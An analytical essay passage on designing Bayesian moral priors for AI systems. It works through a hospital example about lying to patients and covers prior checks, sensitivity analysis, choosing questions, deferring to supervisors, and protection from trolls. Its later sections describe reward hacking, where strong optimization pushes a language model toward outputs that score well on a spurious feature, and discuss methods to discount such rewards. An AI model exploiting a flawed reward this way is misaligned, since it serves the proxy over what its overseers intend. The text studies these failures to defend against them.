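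They do not regard this as a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox. In their account of the Berkeley admissions example, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to enter. The comparison seems to count against their view, because the department figures are the better guide to whether the university favoured men. By the same reasoning, the robot should trust the ranking that all the theories share over the combined figure.

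The result also depends on where each theory's scale starts. If we add 3 to both of act utilitarianism's scores, it still scores the left room one point higher, but the weighted sums become 4 for the left room and 3 for the right. The robot now goes left, although neither theory's recommendation has changed.

If a credence is the probability that a theory is true, it should not depend on which room the robot is considering, just as Armstrong's agent should not make a goal more probable by choosing an action. With any single set of credences in this example, the left room scores exactly one point higher. The robot can account for a poor forecast by changing the scores. If it doubts that the blockade will last, it should lower its estimate of how many lives the insulin will save and keep its credence in utilitarianism the same.

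### Language models and "ethical priors"

A large language model gets many of its moral assumptions from pretraining, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of human writing. Its developers then train it further on chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers. Pretraining acts somewhat like a prior, because it influences how the model extends this later training to cases it does not cover. If a developer trained such a model on the hospital's twenty verdicts, the model would probably classify lying to patients without relatives as wrong too, since hardly anyone writes that the wrongness of such a lie depends on whether the patient has relatives. But the model may also have absorbed prejudices common in its pretraining text, and it would extend those to new cases too.

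A language model's moral leanings are only roughly comparable to a prior. A Bayesian system's designers can read its list of hypotheses and their probabilities, whereas a language model's leanings are spread across billions of parameters. Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, but in ordinary neural-network training, later examples can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.

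Olson rejects the suggestion that designers could train a model on carefully chosen moral examples and then let it keep learning in the world, because later examples could overwrite what it learned first. It would take years or even lifetimes to put a person through millions of hostile examples, but it would be easy to do this to a machine. Developers can avoid what happened to Tay by not training a released model on whatever its users write, but then the model also stops learning from their good corrections.

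Some people have proposed embedding "ethical priors" in machines. They would collect situations that illustrate principles such as truthfulness or respect for life, have experts label them, train a model on the labels, and use that model as the starting point for further learning. Critics object that this is just ordinary training. A prior over moral hypotheses assigns a probability to each rule as a whole, including its verdicts on unlabelled cases. Labelled situations do not provide these probabilities, and the labels can contain the same errors as any other human feedback. A learned prior about how feedback goes wrong would be more useful, since a system could use it to decide how to respond to misleading feedback.

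A related mistake is to express a value by distorting a probability. Suppose 5% of patients with certain symptoms have a dangerous illness. Because missing it could be fatal, a designer who wants a diagnostic system to value life sets the starting probability at 80%. A test that is right 90% of the time then comes back negative. The probability of illness should now be about 0.6%, but the system calculates 31%. It may order harmful treatment for many healthy people, and doctors can no longer trust its figures. The designer should have kept the probability at 5% and specified separately how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

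### Protection from bad teachers and the risk of fixing errors

A very high prior on its own is a weak defence against bad teachers. Suppose a system starts with odds of a million to one in favour of the claim that hitting people for fun is wrong, and treats each person's judgement as independent and 90% reliable. Seven trolls who approve of hitting people for fun would reduce the probability that it is wrong to 17%.

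Olson's axioms would stop the trolls, but so would a better likelihood. If the system assigns a 1% chance to everyone in a group sharing a total bias, unanimous approval from one group can never shift the odds by more than a factor of about 67. The odds that hitting people for fun is wrong then stay above roughly 15,000 to 1, no matter how many trolls join the group. Four groups whose biases have separate causes could still change the system's conclusion, since three unanimous judgements from each would shift the odds by a factor of about twenty million. The system can therefore still learn from a genuine change in moral opinion, which an axiom would prevent.

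A determined attacker might mislead a system that learns from people by posing as four separate groups, whereas an axiom would hold against that. Designers therefore have a good case for using an axiom where wrongly permitting an act would cause grave and irreversible harm, and where people with very different moral outlooks agree that the act should be prohibited. The case is weaker for a rule such as K. A patient who has asked not to hear her prognosis may suffer if the system insists on telling her, and the designers may not have considered such a patient when they wrote the rule.

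The system's designers can prevent users' messages from changing an axiom and still revise it through a separate procedure, such as a public review, if an argument persuades the reviewers. The risk of locking in present errors then depends on who the reviewers are and whom they listen to. The patients whom S would allow the system to deceive have no relatives to speak for them, so reviewers who waited for complaints might never learn of the mistake.

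## Testing a moral prior before and after learning

Designers can check a prior for mistakes without waiting for complaints. Before the system receives any judgements, they can look at what the prior predicts, and after learning, they can look at what the evidence changed.

### Reading verdicts drawn from the prior

In a prior predictive check, a statistician uses the prior to simulate data and checks whether they are plausible. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends the method because people often find simulated data much easier to judge than a complicated prior. To test a moral prior this way, the designers draw a hypothesis at random according to the prior's probabilities and record its verdicts on a list of cases. They repeat this a few hundred times and count how often each pattern of verdicts appears.

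The hospital's designers have three rules: K forbids all lies to patients, S permits lies only to patients without relatives, and N permits all lies. If each rule has a prior probability of 1/3, about a third of the draws protect only patients with relatives. A designer who saw nothing odd in the probabilities would probably notice that. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) also suggests working in the other direction, from outcomes to the prior. If the designers think this pattern should appear in at most one draw in a hundred, they have to give S a prior probability of 0.01 or less.

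The check is more useful when there are too many hypotheses to list. Suppose a system adds up weights for the features of a lie and uses the logistic function to convert the total into a probability that the lie is wrong. It draws each weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one feature, the probability almost always stays between 0.01 and 0.99. With a hundred features present, it falls outside that range in about 65% of draws, so the system starts out nearly certain about most cases even though each weight looks modest. *Bayesian Workflow* notes that this happens in regression models generally. The remedy is a stronger prior on each weight or enough data. Here a standard deviation of 0.1 would restore the spread seen with one feature.

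Designers should simulate the supervisors' answers too, because simulated data depend on both the prior and the likelihood. If each of twenty supervisors has an independent 10% chance of error, they will unanimously condemn a wrongful act only 12% of the time. If designers expect near-unanimous condemnation of torturing a patient for fun, a 10% error rate is too high for that case.

*Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) adds that a prior should leave some probability for data that are extreme but plausible. In ethics, this means some draws from the prior should condemn practices that most people accept. But the designers judge what is plausible, and they may share the prejudices of their time.

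The check can also fail if the cases are poorly chosen. If every listed patient has relatives, for example, draws of K and S look identical. Reading cases one at a time can also hide differences, since Neth's three priors were the same for each emerald on its own and differed only for the pair. Designers should therefore compare verdicts on pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as two patients with the same illness, only one of whom has a family.

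### Varying the prior

After learning, the designers can repeat the calculation with other priors, which statisticians call sensitivity analysis. In the table, S starts at four probabilities, while N always starts at about a third and K gets the remaining probability. The system first receives the twenty condemnations of lies to patients with relatives, then up to three of lies to patients without relatives.

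| S at the start | After the twenty verdicts | After one verdict of "wrong" on a patient without relatives | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.019 | 0.0002 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0014 |
| 0.66 | 0.985 | 0.88 | 0.083 |

If the designers consider any prior for S from 0.01 to 1/3 reasonable, its posterior after the twenty verdicts can be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.5. The verdicts are therefore not enough to choose between K and S. But N's posterior is below 10⁻¹⁷ even if its prior is 0.99, so its prior hardly matters.

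The conclusion about N still depends on the likelihood. If the designers allow a 30% chance that all twenty supervisors share a bias towards "wrong", N falls only from 0.33 to 0.28 on the even prior. A designer who varied the prior but kept the original error model would have reported that the evidence ruled out N.

Someone also has to choose the range of priors. If it includes every value of S between 0 and 1, S can end up anywhere in that range, whatever the verdicts were. Designers could use the priors that passed the predictive check and add some proposed by people who disagree with them. Even a result that is the same under all of these priors may be wrong, because the correct hypothesis may be missing from all of them.

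### Questions that separate the surviving hypotheses

One verdict of "wrong" about a patient without relatives lowers S from 0.5 to 0.1, and three lower it to about 1 in 730. Held-out judgements about patients with relatives could not do this, however many there were. The designers therefore need to find the cases on which the surviving hypotheses disagree and ask about those.

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when a classifier learns a shortcut. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) scores a spurious hypothesis by the share of cases on which it agrees with the true one. If K is right, S scores 1 on the twenty training cases, which makes the spurious correlation complete. S would score 0.8 in a hospital where a fifth of patients have no relatives. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address complete correlations in *ACE and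 Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* by training a system to learn several concepts that fit the data but classify new cases differently.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) uses a similar method in two stages. The system first learns a set of hypotheses that all do well on the training data but make different predictions on unlabelled new inputs. It then uses a small number of labels for those inputs to select one hypothesis. In tests on images and text, this improved performance when the new data differed from the old. But the hypotheses must disagree on some of the unlabelled inputs, so a hospital that collected new cases only from the same ward would gain nothing. Using more than two hypotheses may not help much either, since *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found no meaningful gain from doing so.

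A Bayesian system can score each possible question by how much it expects the answer to reveal:

I = H(answer) − Σ P(h) × H(answer | h)

H is entropy, measured in bits, and the sum runs over the hypotheses h. The first term is the system's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew which hypothesis was true, because supervisors make mistakes. Subtracting it stops the system from choosing questions that people answer nearly at random. For another patient with relatives, K and S predict the same answers, so the score is zero. For a patient without relatives, when K and S each have a probability of 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

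A system can also compare the value of asking first with that of acting immediately. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses this comparison to train agents. In one of its puzzles, an agent that immediately guesses which cup hides a cylinder is right at most half the time, but if it lifts either cup first, it can answer correctly one step later. Similarly, a hospital system that gives K and S even odds acts correctly towards a patient without relatives half the time, but would do so 90% of the time after one verdict.

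This rule works badly for a system that is confidently wrong. If S has probability 0.985, a single verdict of "wrong" lowers it to 0.88 and the system still lies, so a system that evaluates only one question at a time calculates no benefit from asking. Two such verdicts would change its decision, but it assigns only about a 2% chance to receiving both. The designers should therefore choose test questions on which the hypotheses disagree, regardless of the probability the system assigns to each hypothesis.

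### When chosen questions do no better than random ones

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared carefully chosen questions with random ones. They simulated people judging pairs of cases, as participants do in studies that ask which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each learner asked up to 50 questions and then predicted the simulated person's answers to 1,000 new ones.

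Choosing questions by their expected information usually worked better than asking random ones as long as the simulated person's values stayed fixed, even when the person made more mistakes on close comparisons. But if the person judged cases by ten features and changed their mind after 20 or 30 questions, the chosen questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because each choice had relied on answers that no longer applied. The advantage also shrank when the person used features that the learner did not know about, and the learner became less accurate as more features were missing.

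Missing features are the most serious limitation for a moral prior. The formula compares only hypotheses on the list. If lying to young children is permissible and no listed hypothesis mentions age, then a patient's age never makes a question look informative. The designers can ask some questions about randomly chosen patients. If one patient in ten is a young child, twenty random questions have an 88% chance of including at least one. Suppose three supervisors then approve of lying to such a child who has relatives. If K or S is true and errors are independent, the chance that all three would approve is one in a thousand, so the result suggests that something is missing from the list. Asking supervisors for their reasons would help the designers work out what it is, as would including people who object to how the questions describe patients.

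Real people also answer less consistently than the simulations might suggest. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney-allocation study in which participants departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time on some repeated comparisons, and varied more on comparisons they found difficult. If hospital supervisors had an 18% chance of error instead of 10%, three verdicts of "wrong" would lower S from 0.5 to only about 1 in 96.

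### Keeping several priors

Designers can keep a set of priors instead of one and update each by Bayes' rule. The main argument for doing so is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. A probability of 0.5 for S may come from a hundred conflicting verdicts about patients without relatives or from none. If the set's priors for S run from 0.01 to 1/3, a later range of 0.015 to 0.5 shows that nobody has asked about these patients. The range narrows to almost nothing after three verdicts about them.

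The philosopher Adam Elga objected to this approach in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone's set of probabilities for a claim runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and she is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities in her set, so she may apparently refuse both. Nobody with a single probability would do so, because refusing the first makes sense only at 0.6 or above, and refusing the second only at 0.4 or below.

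A defender of sets can reply that the person offered the bets should judge the two refusals together as one bad plan. Elga answers that she would then have to accept the second bet only if she had refused the first, even though refusing the first doesn't change what the second offers. This is a real drawback of using sets, and it would affect a machine that considers its options one at a time. Its designers can reduce the problem by having it compare whole plans when later choices are known in advance. For the hospital, occasionally missing a sure gain seems less serious than reporting 0.5 or 0.015 as though the evidence supported that number.

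Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that starts with a single prior over models of its environment. After updating, it keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result among them. It may also hand the decision to a mentor, and is more likely to do so the more reward it estimates the mentor might gain beyond its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also, with high probability, never be the first to cause certain kinds of event.

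Their proofs assume that the true model has a positive prior, and exact calculation is intractable. Their models also describe how the world works, and their agent observes its reward, whereas the hospital's system never observes whether a lie was wrong. Taking the set from a single posterior would fail to protect the hospital's patients. If S has a posterior probability of 0.985, it covers 95% by itself, so the system drops K and lies without asking. A set of different priors would include one that favours K.

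### Deferring to people when the priors disagree

A cautious system can act when every prior in its set leads to the same action, even if the probabilities differ, and ask a person when the priors lead to different actions. Suppose a wrongful lie is twice as bad as the distress that a permissible lie would prevent. Lying is then the better choice only if the probability that the lie is permissible is above 2/3. After the twenty verdicts, the priors that gave S an initial probability between 0.01 and 1/3 all lead to telling the truth to a patient without relatives, so the system can do that without asking. If the distress were three times as bad as a wrongful lie, the threshold would be 1/4. The even prior would then lead to lying, but the prior that started S at 0.01 would lead to telling the truth, so the system would ask.

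*Position* (2026) describes a related design for coordinating several AI agents. A Bayesian coordinator treats their messages as noisy evidence, chooses which agent to consult next based on the value of the information, and refers the matter to a human operator if its uncertainty stays high. A coordinator with only one prior could miss the hospital's problem, because a system that gives S a probability of 0.985 does not look uncertain.

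Asking supervisors also has to improve the decision. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes this point about classifiers, which should defer the cases an expert would judge better, not every ambiguous case. If all the supervisors mistakenly make an exception to honesty for patients without relatives, referring these cases to them will delay the decision but will not prevent the lies.

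The system refers more cases to people as the set of priors grows. If each prior has an independent 5% chance of dissenting on each case, a system with ten priors would refer 40% of cases, and one with fifty would refer 92%. The designers then need to hire more supervisors, remove some priors or let the system act without unanimity. Waiting can also do harm. A firefighting robot that waits for an answer may save nobody, and a hospital patient who asks about a diagnosis and hears nothing will probably guess the answer. Designers therefore have to specify what the system does when nobody answers, and that choice needs the same moral scrutiny as the others. In the hospital, at least, referrals can stop quickly. When the initial estimates of S lie between 0.01 and 1/3, one verdict of "wrong" about a patient without relatives lowers every estimate to 0.1 or less, which ends the referrals even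 at the threshold of 1/4.

### When a learned reward misleads under pressure

A learned standard may look accurate on ordinary cases but fail on those a system seeks out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example involving language models, which developers often train with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training makes outputs with a high learned reward more frequent. In the example, the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that people happened to reward.

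| Output | Frequency before training | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, average acceptability is 0.743, and acceptability has a correlation of about 0.88 with reward, so a test on typical outputs would be encouraging. Training multiplies each output's frequency by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward, then rescales the frequencies to sum to one. A smaller λ means stronger optimization. At λ = 0.05, average acceptability rises to 0.86 because A displaces B. It falls to 0.78 at λ = 0.01 and 0.55 at λ = 0.005, and approaches 0.4 as λ shrinks further and C takes over. The developers would see an improvement first and might therefore optimize harder.

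Gans recommends a larger λ where developers must build preferences into the model. When objectives may change, he prefers to leave the model broadly capable and select among its outputs afterwards. But selection doesn't correct a faulty reward. A system that generated 100 outputs and kept the one with the highest reward would choose C about 87% of the time. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. Designers should therefore test both typical outputs and the ones their system selects under strong optimization.

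Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tried to prevent such failures by lowering the score of an action when estimates of its value disagree:

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here μ is the average estimated value, σₘ is the disagreement among several learned models, σₕ is the disagreement among human raters, and λ now sets how strongly disagreement counts. With Singha's settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action valued at 10 with a disagreement of 1 from each source scores 3.3, so it ranks below an action valued at 6 with no disagreement.

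Singha tested the method in small grid worlds with a goal worth 10 points and "trap" squares that gave 4 points but counted against the true objective. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, an ordinary learner averaged 4,289.5 trap visits over the last 100 episodes, and the new method averaged 274, or 93.6% fewer. In a separate comparison, the ordinary learner averaged 16.2 visits and the full method about zero. A learner that measured both kinds of disagreement but did not discount for them still averaged 13.5, so measuring uncertainty helped little unless it also affected the agent's choices.

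The result is weaker than it looks. Singha simulated the three raters and made one of them much noisier on the trap squares, so their disagreement marked the traps in advance. The preprint also reports an observed return of 9.1 and a true return of −4.0 for the method on the smallest grid, but gives the gap between them as 3.2 instead of 13.1. An agent would get a return of −4.0 if it used all 40 permitted steps, at −0.1 each, without reaching a trap or the goal. Singha acknowledges that too strong a discount can keep an agent from its goal, and judging by these figures, this may have happened even at the standard setting.

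The method also assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where people or models disagree. All twenty of the hospital's supervisors agreed, and several models trained on their verdicts could all have learned S. If so, the discount would be close to zero for patients without relatives. Training the models to disagree on new cases, as Lee et al. do, could expose the difference between K and S, but the system would still need people's answers to learn which rule to follow.

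### Questions to ask about a proposed prior

- What do a few hundred hypotheses drawn from it imply about pairs of cases that differ in one respect? Have people outside the design team read the verdicts?
- Which of the system's conclusions change when the designers use another prior that a reasonable critic might propose, or a higher error rate, or a chance of shared bias?
- Has anybody asked about the cases on which the surviving hypotheses disagree, and do the people who answered have independent sources of error?
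- How many of the questions were random, and did any answers surprise every hypothesis on the list?
- When the priors in the set recommend different actions, whom does the system ask, how often will that happen, and what does it do if nobody replies?
- Have the designers examined the actions the system picks when it optimizes hard, including actions that were rare in training?
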